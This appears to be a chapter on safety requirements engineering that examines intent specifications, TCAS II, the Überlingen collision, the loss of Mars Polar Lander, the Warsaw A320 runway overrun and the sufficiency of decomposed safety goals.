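A refinement proof shows that a detailed model agrees with an abstract one. It doesn't explain why a requirement exists or what its author assumed about the world, and engineers need to know both before they change a design. *Intent Specifications* (Leveson, 1998) proposes a format that keeps this information beside the requirements. An intent specification has the same contents as any other detailed specification, including goals, hazards, design decisions and code, but it arranges and links them so that an engineer can trace any item to the reason for it.

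In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) wants engineers to link every design decision to the goals and constraints behind it. These links should form a "seamless and gapless record" from the highest requirements down to component designs and operating procedures. Such a record would help an analyst check whether a hazard analysis is still complete, because they could trace each hazard down to its controls and notice any part of the design that has no recorded reason.

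### Seven levels and three dimensions

Each level of an intent specification describes the whole system for a different group of readers.

| Level | Name | Main readers | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Programme management | Managers | Project plans, safety plan, status |
| 1 | System purpose | Customers | Goals, hazards, constraints, assumptions, limitations |
| 2 | System design principles | System engineers | Physical principles and basic design decisions |
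| 3 | System architecture | System and component engineers | What each component does, as inputs and outputs |
| 4 | Design representation | Component designers | Software and hardware designs |
| 5 | Physical representation | Component implementers | Code, assembly instructions |
| 6 | System operations | Operators and maintainers | Manuals, audit procedures, error reports |

*SpecTRM*, by Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl, describes an earlier version of intent specifications with only five levels, from purpose to code. Engineers can write the levels in any order, since almost every project works on several at once. Leveson asks only that all levels be complete when development ends.

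The seven levels make up the first dimension, which she calls intent. The second, part-whole, runs from the whole system to its subsystems and components. The third is refinement, by which she means adding detail in the same vocabulary, a narrower sense than computer scientists give the word. Refinement therefore happens inside a level, because moving down a level changes the vocabulary, for example from what the customer wants to the physics that makes it possible.

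*Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I* (Herring, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes the items at one level as goals and the items at the next level down as the means of achieving them. An engineer therefore follows a link upward to find out why an item exists and downward to find out how the design achieves it. In most specifications the levels differ only in detail, so an engineer who moves up from a piece of code finds a coarser description of the same code.

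Herring and colleagues illustrate the links with a Mars lander. The accident, an uncontrolled descent that destroys the spacecraft, links down to the hazard of touching the surface with an impact greater than 100 N. The hazard links across to a constraint that the lander must descend at less than 10 m/s, and the constraint links down to three design decisions: thrusters, gas-filled balloons, and a speed sensor that prevents the thrusters from stopping too early.

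All the links are in place, but the figure of 100 N can't be right for a lander of normal size. Gravity on Mars is about three eighths of Earth's, so anything over about 27 kg presses on the ground with more than 100 N while standing still. This is only an illustration, and a reviewer would soon correct the figure, but the links alone would not have shown that it was wrong.

### What the formal level can check

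Level 3 can be written in a formal language. Leveson and colleagues designed one called SpecTRM-RL, in which engineers describe each component as a black box, giving only its outputs and the inputs that trigger them. A computer can run the resulting model, and Leveson reports that reviewers learn to read it after a few minutes of instruction.

Engineers write the logic in tables of conditions. The table below comes from the model of TCAS II, a device that warns pilots of possible collisions. It specifies when the software reclassifies another aircraft from a threat to "other traffic". T means the condition must be true, F that it must be false, and a dot that it doesn't matter. The software reclassifies the aircraft if every T and F in at least one column is satisfied.

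| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude reporting is lost | T | T | T | · |
| Bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| Aircraft meets the criteria for nearby traffic | · | · | F | · |
| Aircraft meets the criteria for a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| Aircraft is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

Six conditions can be true or false in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Column D matches the 32 in which the aircraft is on the ground, and the other columns match 13 more, so the table covers 45. The other 19 need a rule elsewhere in the model. A completeness analysis looks for combinations that no rule handles, and a consistency analysis looks for combinations that trigger conflicting rules. People are bad at this checking, but a program can check every combination.

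Leveson also built most of her completeness criteria for software requirements into the syntax of the language. These criteria cover, for example, what the software should do when an expected input does not arrive. The TCAS model treats altitude reporting as lost after six seconds without a valid report. The model of the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, includes faults that TCAS cannot detect as well as those it can.

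This is again relative completeness, because a program can check only the conditions someone has put in the model. It can confirm that the software has a response to six seconds of silence, but not that six seconds is the right limit.

Leveson expects expert review, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most safety-related errors in specifications. She and her colleagues explain in *SpecTRM* that a reviewer may need to know aviation rules, aeronautical engineering and how pilots think to find a subtle flaw in TCAS, and no analysis tool contains all of that knowledge. Computer scientists, aeronautical engineers and pilots all reviewed the TCAS model. The claim rests on the team's experience in industrial projects, and they give no count of the errors each method found. It is still notable because the team designed a formal language and the tools for it.

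### Following the links in TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out whether any is on a collision course. It issues traffic advisories, which show the pilots where the other aircraft is, and resolution advisories, which are instructions to avoid it, such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS is a backup to air traffic control and to the pilots' own lookout.

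Leveson lists six hazards that the designers considered:

1. TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision, in which two controlled aircraft violate minimum separation.
2. It causes or contributes to a controlled manoeuvre into the ground.
3. It causes or contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft.
4. It interferes with other safety systems on board, such as the ground proximity warning.
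5. It interferes with the ground-based air traffic control system, for example with its radar or radio.
6. It interferes with a safety-related instruction from air traffic control, for example to avoid bad weather.

The fifth hazard exists because TCAS transmits in a frequency band that ground radar also uses. Constraint SC.2, which links to this hazard, forbids TCAS to interfere with air traffic control. SC.2.1 narrows this to ground radar, distance-measuring equipment and other radio services in the same band. SC.2.1.2 narrows this further by requiring engineers to control the frequency spectrum of certain TCAS transmissions to protect the neighbouring channels used for distance measurement. All three constraints are at Level 1. SC.2.1.2 links down to item 2.13 at Level 2, where the engineers explain how the design meets this constraint.

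Leveson does not reproduce item 2.13, but two other passages also refer to it: SC.2.2, which requires TCAS units close to each other to transmit less as their number grows, and the description of the table above, which cites 2.13 for the loss of altitude reporting. Item 2.13 may be long enough to cover all these topics, or one of the references may be wrong.

The example has other gaps and errors. SC.2.1.3 links to item "21.4", which is probably a misprint for 2.14, and two different limitations are numbered L4. SC.7.2 requires that reversals of an advisory, such as from "climb" to "descend", be "extremely rare". Leveson points out that nobody could test this, and she found no definition of the term in the TCAS documents she had. Software could detect the link to a missing item and the duplicate number, but not a link to the wrong item or a term whose meaning engineers never agreed on.

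The record is more convincing on assumptions. Requirement 1.18 is for TCAS to protect any two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The assumption recorded below it is that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two of them can approach each other at twice those rates. Leveson writes that without such notes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

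An engineer can use the note to work out what would happen if aircraft became faster. TCAS judges danger mainly by time, using a quantity called tau, which is roughly the number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest:

tau = 3600 × *r* / *v*,

where *r* is the distance between them in nautical miles and *v* is their closing speed in knots. At high altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory when about 35 seconds remain, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on a collision between two aircraft that both carried TCAS. At 1,200 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to 11.7 nautical miles. If each aircraft flew at 900 knots, it would correspond to 17.5, and TCAS would need reliable data on the other aircraft from almost 6 miles further away.

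Another requirement covers airspace with up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. The assumption therefore expired in about 2010, a date that is easy to find in a written record if someone checks.

Leveson also links at least one assumption to a procedure for checking it. Pilots can switch off resolution advisories and keep only the traffic advisories. The designers assumed that pilots would do so on final approach to parallel runways, where two aircraft normally come close together. This assumption links to an audit procedure in Level 6 for finding out how pilots use the switch in practice.

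### One accident and six hazards

Leveson writes that a midair collision is the only accident relevant to TCAS, but hazards 2 and 3 lead to other accidents. An aircraft that flies into the ground or goes out of control can kill everyone on board with no other aircraft nearby.

Leveson does not comment on this mismatch. The most likely explanation is that choosing the design concept led engineers to revisit the list of losses. The original goal of detecting possible collisions gives engineers no reason on its own to think about the ground. A system that only alerted controllers could meet much of that goal without instructing pilots. Once engineers choose a device that tells pilots to climb or descend within seconds, a badly timed "descend" can lead a pilot to fly into a hillside, and a "climb" beyond the aircraft's performance can cause a stall. To prevent this, TCAS receives the aircraft's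 height above the ground so that it can avoid issuing dangerous advisories at low altitude, and it withholds some climb advisories on aircraft that could not follow them safely.

The wording of the hazards supports this explanation. Leveson tells analysts to agree on the accidents, then derive the hazards, and only then begin work on the system concept. But all six hazards refer to TCAS, and the fifth depends on its radio transmissions. The analysts must have had a fairly definite device in mind when they wrote the hazards.

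It is also possible that Leveson left crashes into the ground off the list because everyone in aviation already regards them as unacceptable. In that case only the written list was incomplete, but an analyst who relied on it would still have had a gap in coverage, as the owner of the water tank did when the electric valve added a risk of electric shock.

Links from hazards to accidents could have exposed the mismatch here. Unlike Herring and colleagues' lander example, the TCAS example has no such links. Anyone who tried to add them would have found that two of the hazards had no accident to link to.

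### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two planes died. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control.

The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. The controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's first "descend" advisory.

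In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member said "It says 'climb'", and another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down". Both remarks appear in *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, an appendix to the investigation report.

The hazard list still covered this conflict, because Hazard 1 clearly includes a midair collision to which TCAS contributes. The Boeing left 36,000 feet because of TCAS. If it had stayed there and the Tupolev had descended exactly as it did, the two aircraft would have been about 1,100 feet apart vertically at the moment of the collision. This comparison is rough, since the Tupolev's crew might have flown differently without TCAS. Hazard 6, interference with an instruction from air traffic control, arguably covered the conflict too, but it fits less well. Leveson's examples for it are bad weather and restricted airspace, and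 at Überlingen the controller's instruction interfered with the TCAS advisory, not the other way round.

Exhaustiveness is harder to judge. Leveson writes that TCAS, air traffic control and the airline can all influence how a pilot responds, and that someone has to resolve conflicts between them. She published this ten years after the accident, so it does not show what the designers knew. The design is better evidence. The designers had no practical way to send advisories to controllers automatically, so they had the pilot follow the advisory at once while the co-pilot reported it by radio. This suggests that they foresaw trouble if a controller did not know about an advisory, although they may not have foreseen every way that could happen.

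The clearest failure was an insufficient constraint. Leveson links hazard 6 to constraint SC.3, which requires TCAS advisories to deviate as little as possible from the controller's clearances. SC.3 doesn't cover the whole hazard, because it doesn't settle what the crew should do when an advisory and an instruction conflict. TCAS also has no way to detect what the controller has just said. Its calculations use the other aircraft's distance, bearing, closing speed, altitude and vertical speed.

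The safety argument therefore depended on assumptions about people, in particular that both crews would follow their advisories. Leveson records a related assumption, EA7, that the other aircraft will not defeat the escape with an abrupt manoeuvre. She adds that EA7 constrains pilots and air traffic control, so somebody has to enforce it.

The principle behind TCAS was much clearer than the rules for using it. According to a passage of the BFU report that FlightGlobal quotes, the only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. But nobody had properly enforced this principle or made it an unambiguous rule for every crew. BFU found that the rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, national authorities, manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew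 of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently.

The radio report also failed. The Boeing's co-pilot had left his seat for the lavatory shortly before the first warning. The crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the advisory and 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller, who was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, did not hear them. Even if he had, he would have had very little time to act.

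By then, TCAS equipment included an automatic link for sending advisories to controllers, although it was not yet in use. The original reason for relying on a radio call had at least partly disappeared. An intent specification would have given engineers a place to record that reason, so they could reconsider the procedure when the technology changed. It would not have activated the link or equipped controllers to receive the messages.

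### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

At Überlingen, a known principle did not reach everyone who had to act on it. NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 because of a similar failure within a single project. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000), the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concludes that the lander's engines probably shut down while it was still 40 m above the surface.

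Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander could tip over. But the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, at a height of about 1,500 m.

One of the system requirements had three parts:

- The software had to read the sensors 100 times per second.
- It had to start doing so before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant.
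- It was not to use the data until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a figure that engineers later changed to 40 m.

The second part included its reason, but the third, which was meant to protect against failed sensors and false signals, did not. When engineers wrote the software specification, they carried over the other system requirements on touchdown sensing but left out the third part.

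The review board worked out how the software would then have behaved:

1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.
2. When the legs unfolded, a false signal could last long enough to produce two positive readings. The software then recorded a touchdown and kept it in memory.
3. At 40 m, the software checked whether any sensor was giving a positive reading, which would mean that it had failed. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed.
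4. The software acted on the touchdown in its memory and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s.

A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings. Engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice under conditions like those on Mars. In each test, at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or more, which would have stopped the engines early. For the later lander, engineers corrected the software by adding one line that reset the stored value.

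The explanation is probable but unconfirmed, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other explanations the board considered plausible, such as loss of control or surface conditions too difficult for the landing design.

The analysis covered the hazard in this case, since engineers knew that the engines must not stop early and had required protection against it. Some of them had also seen the false signals that could cause an early stop, in a test on 16 June 1997, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later the software team reviewed its code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The software requirements were not sufficient to meet the system requirement above them, and the people who could have noticed this lacked the necessary information.

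Even including the missing sentence might not have prevented the error. A programmer could have read it and decided that the code already complied, since the engines did not respond to the sensors until the lander reached 40 m. The error was that the software remembered an earlier reading. If the requirement had included the reason, that the legs produce false signals as they unfold, the programmer would have had cause to clear the memory. JPL notes that a test of the missing requirement could also have revealed the error.

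An ordinary traceability check could easily have missed the omission, because the missing sentence was part of a longer requirement and the rest of that requirement did reach the software specification. A table of links would have shown the requirement as traced. An intent specification would have had the same problem unless engineers had made the sentence a separate item.

The review board found more errors in a timer that was meant to switch the lander to backup receiving equipment if no commands arrived. The timer was set to 24 hours, but the software restarted it every time the lander woke from sleep. The lander never stayed awake that long, so the timer could never run out. JPL recommended recording how engineers had derived every such value, much as Leveson does for the 1,200 knots in the TCAS requirement. The timer also had a logic error, which a recorded reason would probably not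 have prevented.

### Do intent specifications help?

Mars Polar Lander is a good argument for writing down reasons, but it did not test intent specifications, and there is little direct evidence that they prevent errors. The TCAS example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the designers of TCAS never worked from the full specification. Leveson and her students wrote the formal model to help certify TCAS, so engineers did use that part on a real system. She wrote Levels 1 and 2 later, as an experiment to show that an intent specification was feasible. The example therefore can't show whether the full specification would have reduced the designers' mistakes.

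Leveson and colleagues report experimental use of parts of their tools on TCAS and a flight management system, and mention a NASA contract to use the method in assessing upgrades to US air traffic control. In *Semantic Decoupling*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist apply an intent specification to the control software of a NASA robot. They use tables of links to estimate how much a change in one requirement would affect the rest of the design, so the links have a practical use even when no accident is in question. *IntentSpec*, a LaTeX package for writing such documents, comes from outside Leveson's circle. Its existence suggests that some other engineers have found the format worth using, but it isn't evidence that the format made their systems safer.

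These are mostly demonstrations by people who helped to develop the method. A more useful study would have two teams make the same change to the same system, one using an intent specification and the other a conventional one, and count the safety constraints each team broke. Some indirect evidence supports the general idea. Leveson and colleagues cite studies that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. The best predictor of safety was top management's concern about it, followed by an effective safety information system.

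## Whether the lower requirements add up to the higher one

On Mars Polar Lander, a table of links would have shown the touchdown requirement as traced even though engineers had lost one of its sentences when writing the lower-level requirements. Even a table with no sentences missing can mislead, because the lower-level requirements linked to a higher-level one may not together guarantee it.

Engineers usually record the links in a traceability matrix, with higher-level requirements as rows and lower-level ones as columns. A mark in a cell means that the lower-level requirement comes from the higher-level one. Software can quickly find empty rows, which show higher-level requirements that nobody has passed down, and empty columns, which show lower-level requirements with no recorded origin.

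Suppose the engineers of the water tank buy a cheaper valve and relax its requirement from 9 seconds to 30. The matrix stays exactly as it was, because the valve requirement still comes from the constraint on overflow. But the water can now reach

1.80 + 0.01 × (1 + 30) = 2.11 m,

which is 11 cm above the rim. Nobody could have seen this from the marks in the matrix. The calculation also needs the rate at which the water rises, 1 cm per second, and that is a domain assumption. It isn't a requirement on any component, so an ordinary matrix has no row or column for it.

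### The Zave–Jackson test

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, developed a test for sufficiency in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets it out with three letters:

- *R*, the requirement, is a condition in the world that the customer wants to be true.
- *E*, the environment assertion, describes what is true of the surroundings however the machine behaves. It contains the domain assumptions.
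- *S*, the specification, describes what the machine must do, using only things that the machine can sense or control.

The test is *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*, meaning that an engineer can deduce *R* from *E* and *S*. The water tank argument had the same form with different letters. Jackson's *S* corresponds to the requirements on the parts, and his *R* to the safety constraint. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the test to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

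Jackson separates *R* from *S* because a machine has no direct contact with most of what its customer cares about. Passengers want a lift to stop level with the floor, but the lift's computer can only switch a motor and read some sensors. In Jackson's example, the sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A computer that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, it will stop 3.75 inches too high, although the computer has done the same thing.

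Jackson insists on the symbol ⊢, for entailment, rather than ⇒, for implication. An implication can be true because of an unwritten fact about the world, in which case it is one more assertion about the environment. Entailment requires *R* to follow from *E* and *S* alone. An engineer who gets stuck on the deduction has usually found an assumption that everyone was making without stating it.

Zave writes that this framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. That is true of the deduction, but the deduction doesn't establish whether *E* is true. Jackson warns that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Programmers can rely on a computer's manual because the makers built the machine to behave as the manual describes, but nobody has made runways conform to a description in this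 way.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the figures for the landing.

An A320 slows down on the ground using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that deploying the spoilers or reversers in the air could be catastrophic, so the software had to keep them closed until the aircraft was on the ground. A computer cannot sense "on the ground" directly,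 so the designers replaced it with conditions that the computer could sense.

| Device | Condition for it to work, once the crew has selected it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

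Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress, so the two together needed at least 12.6 tonnes. Hawkins and colleagues give a simplified version with over 12 tons on each gear, which is about twice the official figure and may be the total for both. The investigators state that the 72-knot condition did not apply to the wheel brakes, but elsewhere they write that the brakes depended on it.

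The crew had a tailwind but expected a crosswind and windshear, a sudden change of wind. So they flew faster than normal and landed with the right wing low, a common technique in a crosswind.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main gear touches the runway |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Crew select full reverse thrust |
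| 9 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully deployed |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after first contact with the runway. When they did not work, he asked his colleague to help, but the brakes only began working about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. The crew could not override the software to deploy the spoilers or reversers.

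### The test applied to the spoilers

The spoilers make the clearest case. Let *G* mean that the aircraft is on the ground, *A* that the crew has selected the spoilers, and *D* that the spoilers are deployed. Let *L* mean that both shock absorbers are compressed, and *W* that the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots. Leaving out the short time that the panels take to move, the argument for the design has five parts:

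- *R*₁: *D* ⇒ *G*. The spoilers deploy only on the ground.
- *R*₂: *A* ∧ *G* ⇒ *D*. If the crew has selected them, they do deploy on the ground.
- *S*: *D* ⇔ *A* ∧ (*L* ∨ *W*). The software deploys them exactly when the crew has selected them and at least one of the two conditions holds.
- *E*₁: *L* ∨ *W* ⇒ *G*. Neither condition can hold in the air.
- *E*₂: *G* ⇒ *L* ∨ *W*. On the ground, at least one of them always holds.

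Both requirements follow. If the spoilers are deployed, then by *S* one of the conditions holds, so by *E*₁ the aircraft is on the ground. If the crew has selected the spoilers and the aircraft is on the ground, then by *E*₂ one of the conditions holds, so by *S* the spoilers deploy.

For nine seconds at Warsaw, *A* and *G* were true but *L* and *W* were both false. The specification *S* required the software to keep the spoilers closed in that case, and it did, so no test of the code against *S* would have found a fault. *E*₁ also held, and *R*₁ held because nothing deployed in the air. But *E*₂ was false, and so *R*₂ failed.

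Hawkins and colleagues describe the high-level safety requirement as not deploying the spoilers in the air, and conclude that the software did not meet the requirement's intent. But the software did meet its literal wording. It failed the other requirement, to slow the aircraft down after landing, which engineers could easily have classed as a performance requirement rather than a safety one. On its own, the requirement not to deploy in the air would allow spoilers that never deploy, just as Sieker's safety postulates allow trains that never move.

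It is also debatable whether *G* was true. The right main wheels and the nose wheel were on the runway, but the wings were still carrying most of the weight. The investigators call the first contact casual and believe it misled the crew into thinking both main gears had touched down. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions only from terms that people can recognise reliably. His example of a bad term is "flight" in an airline's software, since people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "On the ground" has the same weakness. If engineers define it as having both shock absorbers compressed, *E*₂ becomes true by definition and the proof can't fail. But *R*₂ then no longer guarantees what the crew needed, which was braking from the moment they committed to stopping.

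### Why both conditions failed together

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers relied on a false domain property, namely that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. Wheels can stop turning, or never start, when they slide on a film of water (aquaplaning). This explanation accounts for *W* but only for half of *E*₂, because the spoilers would have deployed even without the wheels turning if the shock absorbers had been compressed.

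*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) argues that the two conditions joined by "or" in the specification failed for a common reason. The aircraft's excess speed directly prevented the first condition from being met and helped to prevent the second. At 149 knots, about the speed at which the nose wheel touched, Leyman estimates that the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. Only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, less than the 12.6 needed to compress both shock absorbers. The wheels could not spin up either, because lightly loaded, worn tyres on a flooded runway are very prone to aquaplaning. The "or" makes each condition look like a backup for the other, and an analyst who treated them as independent would have put the chance of both failing very low.

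Leyman also calculates that landing with the wings level would have shortened the delay but not removed it. The shock absorbers would still not have compressed for about four seconds, until the speed fell to about 143 knots.

The braking logic was one of several causes. The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected what the crew did. Leyman estimates that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop in the actual conditions, but the runway was 2,800 m long. If the software had accepted one main gear and the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 m. Leyman gives 2,510 m in his discussion, but according to his table, that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. If the crew had kept to the highest approach speed in Lufthansa's manual, the aircraft would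 have needed 2,700 m. Leyman had to guess some of the inputs, so margins of 55 m and 100 m are too small to show that either change alone would have been enough.

*E*₂ also contains an unstated speed limit. Leyman calculated that the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left 3. Flight 2904 was about 29 knots above the normal speed when it passed through 50 feet. Whether this assumption in the software's safety argument was true therefore depended on the airline's manual and on whether the pilots followed it in a storm. If the designers had recorded such a limit beside the spoiler logic, as Leveson records the assumption behind the 1,200 knots in TCAS, the author of Lufthansa's manual could have seen that the extra 5 knots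 used up most of the margin.

The investigators recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to operate the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated. Such an override would help with *R*₂ but weaken the argument for *R*₁, which would then rely on a new assumption that no pilot uses it in the air.

### Keeping the intent

Hawkins and colleagues use the Warsaw accident to introduce the second of their principles of software safety: "The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." Their third principle is that software must satisfy its safety requirements, and their fourth concerns hazardous behaviour that arises from the design itself. The A320's software satisfied its requirements, so it complied with the third principle, but it breached the second. Projects that only test code against its specification,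 however thoroughly, check only the third principle.

Hawkins and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to include everything relevant in the first high-level requirement, although doing so would solve the problem in theory. Engineers make design decisions throughout development, and each decision calls for more detailed requirements that they cannot know until they have made it. For example, an engineer who writes that the A320's spoilers must stay closed in flight cannot mention the 6,300 kg figure for the shock absorbers, because it applies to one landing gear design that nobody has chosen yet.

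This is a good argument against expecting the top level to be complete, but that level can often contain more than it does. An engineer could have written "the spoilers must deploy within one second of the first main wheel touching the runway" without knowing anything about shock absorbers. The choice of 6,300 kg on each side would then have conflicted with a written requirement. Engineers would still have needed to analyze whether one second was the right limit, or even compatible with a safe bounce.

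Hawkins and colleagues add that a decomposition can fail for reasons other than the surroundings. Software may display a warning exactly as required, but on a cockpit screen so busy that the pilot never notices it. The missing assumption is that the pilot will notice the warning, which software engineers are poorly placed to judge.

The best-known count of such errors comes from spacecraft. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors that engineers found during the integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo. She reports that the safety-related errors most often came from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work correctly, or from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Her sample leaves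 out errors that programmers caught before late testing, and it comes from two decades-old projects, so it can't give a rate for software in general. It does suggest that checking code against its specification will miss many of the errors that remain late in a project, because they are in the specification itself.

### Composable and emergent goals

The Warsaw case involved one function and a few conditions. In a car with several automated features, many components can affect the same outcome, and it may not be obvious which of them need a requirement. In *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*, Black and Koopman (2008) propose that analysts start from a safety goal for the whole system and use Indirect Control Path Analysis to identify which components affect it and how. The analysts then choose a goal coverage strategy, which guides how they write subgoals for those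 components. For example, if a lift must not move with its doors open, the drive motor controls the movement directly, and the door controller and door sensors affect it indirectly, through the commands the motor receives. Black and Koopman tried the method on a distributed lift system and a semi-autonomous vehicle.

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, give mathematical definitions of composable and emergent behaviour. In the language of sufficiency, a safety goal is composable if the subgoals given to the components fully make it up, so that the system meets the goal whenever every component meets its subgoal:

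*G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ⇒ *G*.

An emergent goal does not divide this way. Black and Koopman identify special cases in which engineers can partially decompose an emergent goal, so that meeting the subgoals guards against some violations but not all.

Requirements on individual components may not add up to the goal for the whole system. In an invented example, a car must never accelerate at more than 2 m/s² without a command from the driver. Two automated features can request acceleration, each up to a limit of 1.5 m/s². If the engine computer applies only the larger request, these limits are sufficient. If it adds the requests together, the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² even though both features stay within their limits. Analysts can't tell which it does by examining the features alone. Once they follow the control path through the engine computer and give it a limit too, the goal becomes composable.

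Black and Koopman tested a decomposition on the semi-autonomous vehicle. They used their analysis to derive goals for its key subsystems, then monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals while an implementation of the vehicle ran. Each moment of a run falls into one of four cases.

| | Every subsystem goal holds | Some subsystem goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| System goal holds | The design is working as intended | The subgoal is stricter than necessary, or another component has compensated |
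| System goal fails | The subsystem monitors have missed the violation | The subsystem monitors have caught the violation |

Black and Koopman found that the subsystem monitors caught some violations of the system goals, so the subgoals were useful. A monitor on a subsystem also gives engineers a better idea of where to look. In other cases, the system violated its goal while every relevant subsystem met its own. They call these cases false negatives and conclude that the subgoals did not fully compose the original goal.

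One genuine case of this kind is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency, just as one landing was enough to refute *E*₂. It does not show whether the analysts omitted a component, set a limit too loosely, or relied on a domain assumption that did not hold during the run. Subsystem monitors check the subgoals and not the assumptions, so their output is the same in all three cases. A run with no missed violations would have proved much less, because it covers only the situations the vehicle met.

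Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that people testing the vehicle might not have noticed. This is a practical reason to keep checking the original goal after engineers have divided it up. In the acceleration example, a single sensor measuring the car's acceleration would detect 3 m/s² regardless of how the software had produced it.

### Contracts between components

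Researchers in contract-based design argue that if sufficiency fails because assumptions stay hidden, every component should come with a written contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, describes the standard form. Component A guarantees *p* as long as its surroundings guarantee *q*, and component B guarantees *q* as long as its surroundings guarantee *p*. When the two are combined, each provides what the other needs, and the system guarantees both *p* and *q*.

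This apparently circular argument is sound if neither component can break its guarantee until after the other has broken its own, because then neither can be the first to fail. The engineer who assembles the system has to check that something guarantees each assumption and that the guarantees together entail the system's requirement. This is the Zave–Jackson test applied to many machines, each of which is part of the others' environment.

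Contracts can cover faults as well. Elmqvist, Nadjm-Tehrani and Minea, in *Safety Interfaces for Component-Based Systems*, propose that suppliers deliver each component with a safety interface. For a given safety property of the whole system, the interface describes surroundings in which the component is safe, and lists the single and double faults that it can tolerate, with the conditions under which it can tolerate them. An algorithm derives the first part:

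1. Start with no restriction on the component's surroundings.
2. Use a model checker, a program that searches the states of a model, to look for a behaviour that violates the safety property.
3. If it finds one, restrict the surroundings to exclude that behaviour, and search again.
4. Stop when the model checker finds no more violations.

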